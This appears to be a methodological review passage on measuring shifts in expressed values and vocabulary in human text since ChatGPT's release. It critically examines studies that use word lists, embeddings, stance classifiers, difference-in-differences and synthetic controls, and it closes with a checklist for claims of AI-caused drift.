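The simplest way to measure expressed values is to count words from a list. Psychologists made the Moral Foundations Dictionary for this purpose. It sorts words by five moral concerns: harm, fairness, loyalty to one's group, authority and purity. In *Twentieth century morality*, Wheeler, McGrath and Haslam (2019) tracked how often the words in these five lists, and in a sixth list of general moral words such as "good" and "evil", appeared in Google Books from 1900 to 2007. They expressed each word's frequency in a given year as a percentage of its frequency in its peak year, then averaged the words in each list.

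General moral words declined steeply until about 1980 and then rebounded. Words about harm also rose sharply after 1980, while words about authority peaked in the late 1960s. By 2007, moral language was far more common than the 1900–1979 trend would have predicted, and generative AI could not have been the cause. Wheeler and colleagues used the whole English collection, so some of the early decline may reflect the growing share of scientific books that Pechenick and colleagues found.

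They smoothed each series by averaging each year with the three years before and after it. This is harmless when studying a century, but in a study of ChatGPT it would mix text from 2025 into the figure for 2022.

The words on a list may not rise and fall together. Wheeler and colleagues checked this by splitting each list at random and correlating the two halves over time. Five lists had reliabilities of 0.90 or more, but the fairness list scored −0.82, meaning one half tended to fall when the other rose. Its nearly flat average is therefore not good evidence that concern with fairness hardly changed.

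Words also have several senses, and these change over time. The website for Jonathan Haidt's book *The Righteous Mind* describes a count of moral words in the US Congress, where some uses of "authority" came from phrases like "a leading authority", which have nothing to do with respect for hierarchy. *Evolution of the Moral Lexicon* (Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues, 2024) criticises frequency studies for assuming fixed meanings. It gives the example of "discrimination", which in the 1800s referred to telling things apart, such as kinds of fruit, and now usually refers to unjust treatment.

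An invented example shows how a change in vocabulary can look like a moral change. A fairness list includes "discrimination" but not "unequal treatment". All figures are uses per million words:

| What writers mean | Expression | On the list? | Baseline | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unjust treatment | "discrimination" | Yes | 20 | 12 |
| Unjust treatment | "unequal treatment" | No | 10 | 18 |
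| Telling things apart | "discrimination" | Yes | 10 | 4 |
| Total on the list | | | 30 | 16 |
| Total about unjust treatment | | | 30 | 30 |

Measured by the word list, concern with fairness appears to have nearly halved, but writers mention unjust treatment exactly as often as before. Language models could easily cause this kind of error, because they use some synonyms more than others. Researchers can catch it by searching for several terms for the same subject and reading a sample of the sentences they find.

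### Association tests on embeddings

An association test uses embeddings to measure which groups of people a word is closest to. Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, averaged the positions of words for women, did the same for men, and compared the distances from each job title or adjective:

association with women = distance to the men's average − distance to the women's average

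If "librarian" were 0.95 from the men's average and 0.90 from the women's, it would score +0.05. Garg and colleagues calculated such scores for each decade of the Corpus of Historical American English from 1910 to 1990. In every decade, jobs with a larger share of women in the census had higher scores. A score of −0.05 corresponded to a workforce about 12% female in any decade. Because this relationship was stable, a change in the score isn't just an artifact of the measurement.

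Census data don't cover adjectives, so the researchers compared those scores with surveys from 1977 and 1990 in which people had rated adjectives as typical of men or women. The scores agreed with the ratings in both periods, though individual words can be odd. The adjectives most closely associated with women were "charming", "placid" and "delicate" in 1910, and "maternal", "morbid" and "artificial" in 1990.

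The score can change even when attitudes don't, because newspapers will mention more female doctors if more women become doctors. The average job score moved towards zero between the 1950s and the 1990s, as women's share of those jobs rose. In a separate analysis of recent news text, however, people's ratings of how stereotypically female a job was predicted its score better than the actual share of women did. The test therefore measures stereotypes as well as employment, so a study of drift should subtract the change that employment figures would predict.

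Results also depend on which words researchers use to represent a group. *A Framework for the Computational Linguistic Analysis of Dehumanization* lists the nearest neighbours of "gay" and "homosexual" in The New York Times. In 2015 the neighbours of "gay" included "couples", while those of "homosexual" included "bestiality". A researcher who tracked only "homosexual" could miss an improvement in how the newspaper wrote about gay people, because writers with friendlier attitudes may have stopped using the word. Using surnames to represent ethnic groups can also distort results. When Garg and colleagues did this, the job most closely associated with white Americans was "smith", which is also a surname.

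### Stance classifiers and models as raters

A stance classifier labels whether each text supports, opposes or is neutral on a particular position. Unlike a word list, it can in principle distinguish a demand to end discrimination from a claim that discrimination is exaggerated. But arguments and slogans change, so a classifier trained on debates from 2019 may mislabel those from 2025.

Many researchers now use a general-purpose language model instead. Bhatia and colleagues had GPT-4o label the stances in their study, and two of the team agreed with its labels on 92% of a sample of 100. That accuracy is good, but they measured it on answers from models, so it may not carry over to newspaper columns from 2016.

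Freezing the model keeps the standard constant, but the model's error rate can still change with the style of the texts. Suppose 20% of texts are truly neutral in both periods, and the model recognises all of them. It also mislabels 4% of one-sided texts as neutral in the baseline, and 12% in the later period because the prose has become more cautious. The measured neutral share then rises from 23.2% (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.04) to 29.6% (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.12), although the true share is still 20%. This is another reason for people to check a sample of the model's verdicts from each period.

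### A trial with 100 writers

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) provides three kinds of evidence that models change the views people express. The first is a trial in which 100 Americans each wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly chose 45 of them to write without a model and let the other 55 use GPT-4o-mini however they liked. They then divided the 55 into 28 light users, who had the model write less than 40% of the text, if any, and 27 heavy users.

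GPT-4o classified each essay as arguing for, arguing against or neutral. Neutral essays were 68.9% more common among heavy users of a language model than in the group without one. This increase is relative, so a 30% share of neutral essays would rise to about 51%. Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice.

The writers chose how heavily to use the model, so the comparison between heavy users and the others is not randomised. People with no firm opinion may have been more willing to let the model write. These invented figures show what could happen if the model changed nobody's stance:

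| Group | Writers | Neutral essays |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 45 | 14 (31%) |
| Heavy users | 27 | 14 (52%) |
| Light users | 28 | 3 (11%) |
| Everyone offered the model | 55 | 17 (31%) |

Heavy users are 67% more likely than writers without a model to write a neutral essay, but only because the undecided writers chose heavy use. That is almost the increase that Abdulhai and colleagues found. Comparing everyone offered the model with everyone else preserves the randomisation and correctly shows no difference. With groups this small, though, that comparison would reliably detect only differences of about 26 percentage points or more.

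Abdulhai and colleagues infer that the essays failed to convey what their writers thought. The writers' answers about voice make this plausible, but the questionnaire before the essay did not ask for their opinions about money and happiness. The trial therefore measured only the values expressed in the essays and cannot show whether the writers held them.

### Essays from 2021, revised by people and by models

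The second experiment avoids self-selection by using a small baseline from before ChatGPT. Eighty-six university students each drafted an essay for or against self-driving cars in 2021, received comments from an expert, and revised the draft. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. The students' own revisions show what people did with the same material without a model.

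The students made small changes in varied directions, while the models made larger ones. When the researchers mapped the essays with embeddings, the models' versions had all moved in much the same direction, to an area that contained no human essay. When asked for a general revision, the models cut pronouns by 40% to 60%. They also used more positive and more negative words.

Some edits changed the argument. One student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, asked only to revise the grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the conclusion. Abdulhai and colleagues think the edits generally moved essays towards support for self-driving cars. They base this on examples and the embedding maps, but a count of stances before and after revision would be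 stronger evidence.

They also report large changes even when they asked for minimal edits. But the "minimal" prompt in their appendix told the model to rewrite the essay at a similar length, which does little to encourage small edits. Requests to fix grammar produced much smaller shifts. On one embedding map, Gemini moved the essays by about 0.04 when asked to fix grammar and 0.35 when asked for the "minimal" rewrite. Drift in published text may therefore depend heavily on what people ask for and how many of the changes they accept. This experiment did not test the second factor.

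### Peer reviews with different standards

The third source of evidence is peer reviews from ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference. Pangram's detector had classed 21% of the reviews as machine-written. Abdulhai and colleagues selected about 9,000 papers that had one review classed as machine-written and one classed as fully human, then used a model to pick out up to three strengths and three weaknesses of the paper from each review.

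The values measured in these reviews are standards for judging research. About 17% of human reviews named clarity as a strength and 14% named a lack of clarity as a weakness, compared with 12% and 6% of machine-written reviews. Only about 4% of machine-written reviews praised reproducibility, but that was more than twice the share of human reviews that did.

Reviews written by a model also gave higher scores. The paper's abstract puts the difference at a full point, but the averages in the main text are 4.43 and 4.13, a gap of 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Comparing reviews of the same submission controls for its quality but not for differences between reviewers, since those who have a model write their reviews may be more lenient or know less about the subject. A comparison with reviews from before 2022 would show whether the conference's overall standards have changed.

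### Political comments on Reddit

*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) studies 6.9 million posts and comments from r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. It compares the three months before ChatGPT's release with the three months after, then subtracts the change over the same months a year earlier (a method called difference-in-differences).

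Wang and colleagues scored each comment's slant from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative), using phrases typical of Democrats or Republicans in Congress in 2021. By this measure, liberal authors became 0.0030 more liberal after the release, relative to the year before, and conservative authors 0.0026 more conservative. Wang and colleagues consider this substantial because it is enough to move a typical comment into the most extreme 30% on its side. But the scores are tightly bunched around zero, so even a tiny shift greatly changes a comment's rank.

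Their regression results show where the difference comes from:

| Authors | Change in 2021–22 | Change in 2022–23 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | +0.0029 | −0.0001 | −0.0030 |
| Conservative | −0.0029 | −0.0003 | +0.0026 |

Neither group moved much when ChatGPT appeared. Nearly all of the difference comes from the year before, when both groups moved towards the centre. That movement is to be expected because Wang and colleagues classified authors by their comments from June to December 2021, which includes the "before" months of the comparison year. Someone with no leaning who happened to mention "gun violence" that autumn would count as liberal, and would seem to become more moderate once they changed the subject. In 2022 both the "before" and "after" months fell outside the classification period, so this could not happen.

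This effect, known as regression to the mean, should be strongest for people who comment rarely, because a few comments are a poor guide to anyone's politics. The apparent polarisation was about four times as large among less active authors. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to heavier use of ChatGPT. As a placebo test, they also moved the release date six months or a year earlier, and got shifts about as large in the opposite direction. They take this as evidence against an existing trend towards polarisation, but a method that produces such large effects without ChatGPT can't show that ChatGPT caused this one.

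The slant score is also a weak measure. "Gas prices" counts as a conservative phrase even when a liberal uses it. Of seven machine classifiers compared with the score, the best explained only 0.1% of its variation.

The fall in hostility is more convincing because it did happen in 2022–23. Hostility fell by about 0.004 from an average of 0.504, or about 3% of a standard deviation. However, the preceding months included the campaign for the November 8 midterm elections, and 2021 had no such campaign, so hostility may have fallen simply because the election was over.

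Wang and colleagues observe only the release date and infer who used AI from features of the text. They label a comment "LLM-assisted" if its human-probability score from a detector is in the lowest 30%, so 30% of the comments would qualify even in a sample from 2015. Their finding that "human" comments also became less hostile is therefore weak evidence that people adopted a chatbot's manners. They do stress that their results cannot show what people believed, only what they expressed.

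### Surveys as an outside check

Elections, wars and social movements change expressed values with or without AI. Garg and colleagues found that the adjectives associated with women changed most sharply in the 1960s and 1970s, during the women's movement. A baseline with many years of text shows how fast attitudes were already changing and how often they reversed direction.

Repeated surveys provide a check that doesn't rely on published text. The World Values Survey has asked people in dozens of countries many of the same questions since 1981. Researchers can compare its results with the stances that texts take on the same question:

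| Texts | Survey answers | Explanations to examine first |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | Changed in the same direction | A real change in people's views, whatever caused it |
| Changed | Unchanged | Machine text, a different mix of writers, or a new style |
| Unchanged | Changed | Writers who are unlike the public, or texts that lag behind it |

The first row doesn't rule out an effect from language models, because chatbots may have influenced the people who answered the survey. The survey's waves are also years apart, so it can't show exactly when a change happened. The seventh wave ran from 2017 to 2022 and combines answers from before and during the pandemic. Annual national surveys can date changes more precisely if they kept the same question wording and the same way of reaching people. A newer problem with online surveys is that some respondents may have a chatbot write their answers.

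### Whose values the baseline records

A baseline of English web pages such as C4 draws heavily on American sites, so it represents values elsewhere poorly. If Kenyan writers adopted American attitudes from a chatbot, a comparison with this baseline might show no drift, because most of the text would still come from Americans, whose attitudes had not changed.

Values in text differ between countries. *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language* applied association tests to Wikipedia in 82 languages and Common Crawl in 75, and found stronger gender stereotypes in richer and more individualistic countries. However, the test words were translated from an English set, and the associations they measure, such as men with careers and women with family, may not be the most important ones everywhere.

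National collections can fill some of the gaps. *Quantification of Gender Bias and Sentiment Toward Political Leaders* uses articles from Kenya's *Daily Nation* from 1998 to 2019 and excludes those by international agencies such as Agence France-Presse, so that the results reflect Kenyan writing. *Sexist textbooks* compares 1,255 schoolbooks from 34 countries. Schoolbooks record what education authorities want children to learn, which may differ greatly from what the children's parents believe.

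### Changes that people may welcome

Some value drift may be good. Many people would welcome a decline in job stereotypes like the one Garg and colleagues measured, or less hostility between political opponents. A baseline from 2019 contains that year's prejudices, and it isn't a moral standard just because it predates generative AI. Even the more positive tone of AI pages could come from kindness or empty marketing.

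Researchers can report the direction and size of a change without judging it, and readers who disagree about immigration can still agree on how many articles favour it. Calling the change harmful requires a further argument, which may concern how the change came about as well as its results. Someone glad that political comments have become more polite might still object if a company's training choices had altered what millions of people appeared to say. The writers themselves may not mind. In Abdulhai and colleagues' trial, the heavy users were about as satisfied with their essays as people who had written alone, even though they felt the essays did not sound like them.

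## Finding out whether language models caused the change

A departure from the earlier trend after November 2022 doesn't by itself show that chatbots were responsible, because other things also changed after that date.

News is the most obvious other cause. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) ranks the words whose use changed most clearly in science and technology podcasts after ChatGPT's release. The four words that fell most steeply were "pandemic", "vaccine", "corona" and "virus". "GPU" and "Python", both used in AI development, became more common. People say "GPU" more often because they talk about AI more, which they would do even if chatbots had not influenced how they speak.

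Platforms also change their rules. Twitter began letting paying users write posts of up to 4,000 characters in February 2023, so longer posts there may be unrelated to chatbots. Measuring tools can change too. Yakura and colleagues noticed an unnatural rise in "um" in YouTube's automatic transcripts from about May 2020, probably because YouTube had switched to software that included the word, so they transcribed all their recordings themselves with a single program.

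A different mix of authors can look like a change in how people write. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) found em dashes, which chatbots use heavily, in 12.9% of congressional press releases in 2022, 14.7% in 2024 and 24.8% in 2025. But a new Congress took office in January 2025, bringing new members and press staff, so the most convincing comparison would follow offices that were there before and after. (The study's checks for other explanations found none, but its conclusions call the result exploratory because it failed a validation standard set in advance.)

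Finally, language also changes on its own. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) raises the possibility that chatbots overuse words that were already becoming more common, in which case they would be speeding up a change they did not start.

### Looking for a break in the trend

In an interrupted time series, researchers fit a line to the data and let it jump or bend at the date of an event:

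frequency = starting level + old slope × months since the start + jump + change in slope × months since the event

The last two terms are zero before the event. Suppose a word was used 10 times per million words when ChatGPT came out, and its rate had been rising by 0.1 a month. If the rate then rises by 0.3 a month, with no immediate jump, it reaches 17.2 after two years instead of the expected 12.4. The change in slope, 0.2 a month, accounts for the whole difference of 4.8 (0.2 × 24). To attribute that difference to ChatGPT, researchers have to assume that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else relevant happened at about the same time.

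*Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* applied this method to 638,937 abstracts from arXiv and medRxiv, a site for medical preprints. In AI preprints, a standard measure of reading difficulty began to rise by an extra 0.54 school grades a year, mostly because words became longer. The method found no significant change for "delve" because it fits a single straight line after the release, which averages out the word's rise and fall. The study does not attribute any particular change to language models. One reason for caution is that medRxiv opened in June 2019, so most of its "before" period falls in the pandemic.

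The break may also come late. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) found no jump in em dashes in medRxiv preprints when ChatGPT came out. By the study's measure, the share of preprints with em dashes stayed near 4% for three more quarters, doubled in 2024 and reached 23.5% in the third quarter of 2025. Gradual adoption of chatbots could explain the delay. But each month of delay gives other causes more time to act, so the timing is weaker evidence than an immediate jump would have been.

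### Comparing people with and without the tool

A comparison group can remove the effect of anything that happened to everyone. In a difference-in-differences analysis, researchers subtract the change in a group without access to a tool from the change in a group with access. (The Reddit study of political comments had no such group and used the previous year instead.)

The petition website Change.org provided a real comparison group in 2023, when it added a feature that has an OpenAI model draft the petition. Writers in the United States, Britain and Canada all had it from October 2, but Australians had to wait about eleven weeks longer. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, used the delay to measure the feature's effect. These invented petition lengths show the calculation:

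| Median words per petition | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries with the feature | 110 | 170 | +60 |
| Australia | 105 | 111 | +6 |

effect = (170 − 110) − (111 − 105) = 54 words

The real estimate was also an increase of about 54 words, on a median of 110. Petitions became 1.5 school grades harder to read, and their average similarity rose by 0.056 from 0.240. Some of the rise in similarity may come from the extra length, since Liu and Shu found that longer texts score as more similar. The petitions were no more likely to attract signatures or comments.

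This design assumes that without the feature, petitions in both groups would have changed by the same amount (parallel trends). Corpus and colleagues checked that the groups had moved in parallel for 65 weeks beforehand. New Zealand and India also got the feature late but failed this check, which left Australia as the only comparison country in the main analysis. The design cancels out events that affected petitions equally everywhere, but it would not cancel out the effects of an event confined to Australia. Australians voted in a referendum on an Indigenous advisory body on October 14, 2023, in the middle of the comparison period.

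To check whether the feature had merely attracted different writers, Corpus and colleagues looked at people who had written two petitions. The second petition was 39% longer than the first if the writer had gained access to the feature in between. It was only 6% or 7% longer if the writer had access both times or neither time.

### Why clean comparison groups are rare

Australians didn't have the new feature, but they could already use ChatGPT. By mid-December, a classifier flagged 27.7% of their petitions as AI-generated, compared with 67.9% in the countries with the feature. The comparison therefore measures the effect of adding the feature when people already had chatbots. If all the flags were correct and every AI draft added the same number of words on average, the 40-point difference in AI use would capture only about 59% of AI's total effect on average petition length.

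It is even harder to find people whom ChatGPT itself has not reached. Italy blocked it for about four weeks in spring 2023, but that gave habits very little time to change, and anyone with a VPN could get round the block. People who never use a chatbot are not an unaffected comparison group either. In a simulation by Yakura and colleagues, a word favoured by one central source spread even to speakers who had no direct contact with that source.

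A partly exposed comparison group usually makes the estimate too small, because both groups move in the same direction. It can also make the estimate too large if people who avoid chatbots start avoiding words typical of chatbots, because the gap between the groups then includes their reaction.

### Building a comparison from other words

When researchers have no suitable group of people for comparison, they can compare a word with other words. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses this method on the abstracts and talks of researchers at machine learning conferences. Eight words that ChatGPT uses especially often, such as "crucial" and "enhance", became more common in both. In the talks, their combined rise was 5.8 standard deviations above the average for groups of similarly frequent words. But Geng and colleagues point out that speakers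 may have prepared their talks with a language model, in which case the words could have come from a script.

Yakura and colleagues avoided this problem by studying unscripted speech. The 2026 version of their study starts with 1.4 million English-language podcast episodes from 2017 to April 2026. They kept episodes with at least two speakers who took turns, then used a classifier to remove those that sounded scripted. They trained the classifier on 399 episodes that three people had rated for signs of spontaneity, such as hesitations and corrections, and it was about 90% accurate. The filtering left 824,634 episodes, or 737,083 hours.

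For each word, the researchers built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other words whose use had followed the same path over the six years before ChatGPT. The mix for "delve" was 24% "arc", 20% "dose", 16% "convey", 12% "trauma" and 11% "Mars", with smaller amounts of a few others. These words otherwise have little in common with "delve". If the mix implies that 1% of episodes would contain "delve" and 1.44% do, the word is 44% above its synthetic control.

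Three things have to be true for that gap to measure ChatGPT's effect:

- Speakers did not change their language in anticipation of the release.
- The mix tracked the word closely for a long time beforehand, so the match is unlikely to be luck.
- ChatGPT did not affect the words in the mix.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. If speakers replaced "explore" with "delve", a mix containing "explore" would fall, making the rise in "delve" look larger than it was. Yakura and colleagues therefore excluded the 20 words closest in meaning to each target word, as well as any word that ChatGPT noticeably over- or underuses.

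They also used the comparison words as placebos. They gave each of 100 such words its own synthetic control and measured how far the word diverged from it after ChatGPT's release relative to before. "Delve" diverged more by this measure than all 100, which gives a p-value of 1/101, or about 0.01, the lowest the test can produce.

| Podcasts | "Delve" 13–18 months after release | 95% interval | "Delve" in November 2025–April 2026 | 95% interval |
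|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | +22% to +63% | −15% | −35% to +8% |
| Education | +32% | −5% to +75% | −11% | −40% to +31% |
| Business | +31% | 0% to +67% | −30% | −50% to +3% |
| General sample | +9% | −15% to +32% | −35% | −57% to −7% |
| Sports | −7% | −40% to +41% | −38% | −68% to +13% |

Use of "delve" clearly rose in science and technology, then clearly declined from its peak. The evidence that it then fell below its normal level is weaker. Only the general sample has an interval that excludes zero, and "delve" had not clearly risen there. Perhaps people who had never picked up the word began to avoid it. The synthetic control may also have become unreliable, since by then the researchers were extending it more than three years beyond the data they had fitted it to.

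The peak months run to May 2024, and "delve" was becoming known as a sign of AI that spring, so some episodes from the peak may contain the word only because the hosts were discussing it. This can't explain the rise of less famous words. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favours most, 28 became more common relative to their synthetic controls, 13 of them by a statistically credible margin. Eight became less common, two of them credibly, including "underscore". "Delve" fell back, but "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed at their higher levels.

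### An experiment on picking up words

The podcasts can't show how any individual came to use a word, so Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment with 496 people. Each participant played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". The researchers assigned the synonyms at random.

During the game, participants described pictures aloud. They used a given synonym in 61% of cases when the chatbot used it and 17% when it did not. They then did three minutes of unrelated puzzles and described new pictures with no chatbot present. The figures were then 58% and 23%. When asked to choose between the two synonyms, they picked the chatbot's 63% of the time. Only 15 of the 496 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words.

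The assignment was random, so the chatbot must have caused the difference. But people also pick up words from one another in conversation, and Yakura and colleagues describe the chatbot's effect as similar in size. The experiment lasted a single session, so it can't show whether anyone still said "mug" the next day.

The experiment and the podcasts together are good evidence that people have adopted at least a few words from chatbots. The experiment shows that contact with a chatbot can change what people say, and the podcasts show that a similar change happened in speech that nobody could have pasted from a chatbot. The podcasts don't show which podcasters used ChatGPT, or whether the rest picked up the words from articles or other speakers. *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, which found a more modest and selective shift in unscripted speech, describes the study needed to find out.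 It would follow the same speakers for years and record what machine text they encounter, how they use AI and which words they choose. Neither part of Yakura and colleagues' study tests whether people also adopt a chatbot's factual errors or its values.

### Do the largest changes match the models?

If language models are the cause, the words they favour most should change most. Yakura and colleagues measured these preferences by having OpenAI's models revise older human texts, then comparing word use before and after. They ranked 3,535 words this way. The table gives the average extra growth in speech after ChatGPT's release, converted from a logarithmic scale:

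| Words by strength of ChatGPT's preference | Extra growth per year |
|---|---|
| Top 1% | 7.2% |
| Top 2% | 5.9% |
| Top 5% | 3.5% |
| Top 10% | 3.0% |
| All words | 0.9% |

When the researchers shuffled the preferences among the words, the top 1% grew by less than about 3% in 95% of the shuffles. However, the words that ChatGPT most avoids did not become less common, so people seem to have picked up some of the words it favours without giving up those it avoids.

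Podcasters could have developed a taste for more formal words for other reasons, which would produce the same pattern. Placebo dates help rule this out. Yakura and colleagues repeated a simpler version of the calculation as if ChatGPT had come out on each of 28 earlier dates. The extra growth for the top 1% averaged 0.1% a year on those dates, compared with 7.9% on the real one. Their p-value of 0.034 is probably too low, because the 28 tests are not independent. Each uses 42 months of data, and any two share at least 15 months. The largest break came at an assumed date of September 2023, so the test points to the period after ChatGPT's release rather than to the month of release.

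Matching several release dates is better evidence than matching one, because another cause is unlikely to match them all. On Change.org, the verb "implement" spiked in petition titles as writers in each country gained access to the AI feature. The Korean abstracts also fit this pattern, since their marker words changed along with the models.

The history of "delve" is harder to interpret. When GPT-3.5 revised scientific abstracts, the odds that an abstract contained the word were about 380 times those for the originals. That ratio fell to 100 for GPT-4 Turbo and 40 for GPT-4o, and GPT-5 used "delve" less than the original abstracts did. In podcasts, the word peaked around mid-2024, soon after GPT-4o became free to use. By then, many people had also heard that "delve" was a sign of AI, so the timing doesn't establish whether its use declined because people were hearing it less or because they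 were avoiding it.

### When people avoid the words

*Machine Speech, Human Speech* (Mezeklieva, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, collects reports of writers who have dropped "delve" or the em dash, or who add mistakes on purpose, so that nobody takes their work for a chatbot's. To distinguish this avoidance from the effects of changes in the models, researchers could sort marker words by whether the public associates them with chatbots and whether current models still use them. Avoidance is the likely reason if a well-known marker declines in people's own writing while models go on using it. If an obscure marker declines after models drop it, people have probably just stopped encountering it.

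When some writers avoid a word, they can also hide its adoption by others, much as average similarity can stay the same while two groups of writers move apart. If everyone once used a word equally often, and three in ten writers then double their use of it while another three in ten stop using it, the total count will stay the same.

Mezeklieva tested what happens when people have to keep finding new ways to sound different from machine text. The experiment began with 21 short news articles by GPT-5.2. Each article went through five rounds of editing, with a new person in each round trying to make it read as more human. Between rounds, GPT-5.2 imitated the latest edits in two other articles, which the next person was shown as examples of the machine's style.

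People who wanted to stand out from a machine thought they could. A chain of edits would have ended early if two people in a row had judged their own changes a failure, and no chain did. But the vocabulary became less varied from round to round, while sentence structure showed no comparable change.

The experiment didn't test whether readers found the edited articles more human. All 21 chains had the same task, so repeated editing for any purpose might have simplified the vocabulary. Participants may also have been removing a feature of machine text. AI help widened the vocabulary of the petitions on Change.org and of the Indian participants in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, so plainer words may now seem more human.

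A fall in the use of marker words therefore doesn't show that language models have stopped influencing how people write. Newer markers may have replaced the old ones. And if people avoid a word because they associate it with chatbots, chatbots are still influencing their writing.

### A checklist for claims of AI-caused drift

The early questions are about whether there is any drift to explain. If one of them has an unsatisfactory answer, the later ones matter less.

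1. Does the change exceed the earlier trend, and does the same method find little or nothing when applied to years before 2022?
2. Did the researchers use the same sources and the same software for both periods? Does the result hold among people who wrote or spoke in both?
3. Did they choose the words and the date of the break before looking at the later data? A list of words picked because they rose will always show a rise.
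4. What else happened around that date, including news, new platform rules and changes in who was writing?
5. Who or what is the comparison group, and how much contact has it had with language models?
6. How does the result rank among placebo dates or words, and how many of those placebos are really independent?
7. Is the change larger for the features that models favour most, or in the places that got access first?
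8. If the claim is that people themselves have changed, does the evidence come from unscripted speech or supervised writing, where they could not have pasted machine text?
9. If the claim is that the influence has faded, did the researchers look for newer markers and for deliberate avoidance?
10. Does the claim go beyond what the researchers measured? A rise in "meticulous" on English-language podcasts is not evidence that people's values have changed.
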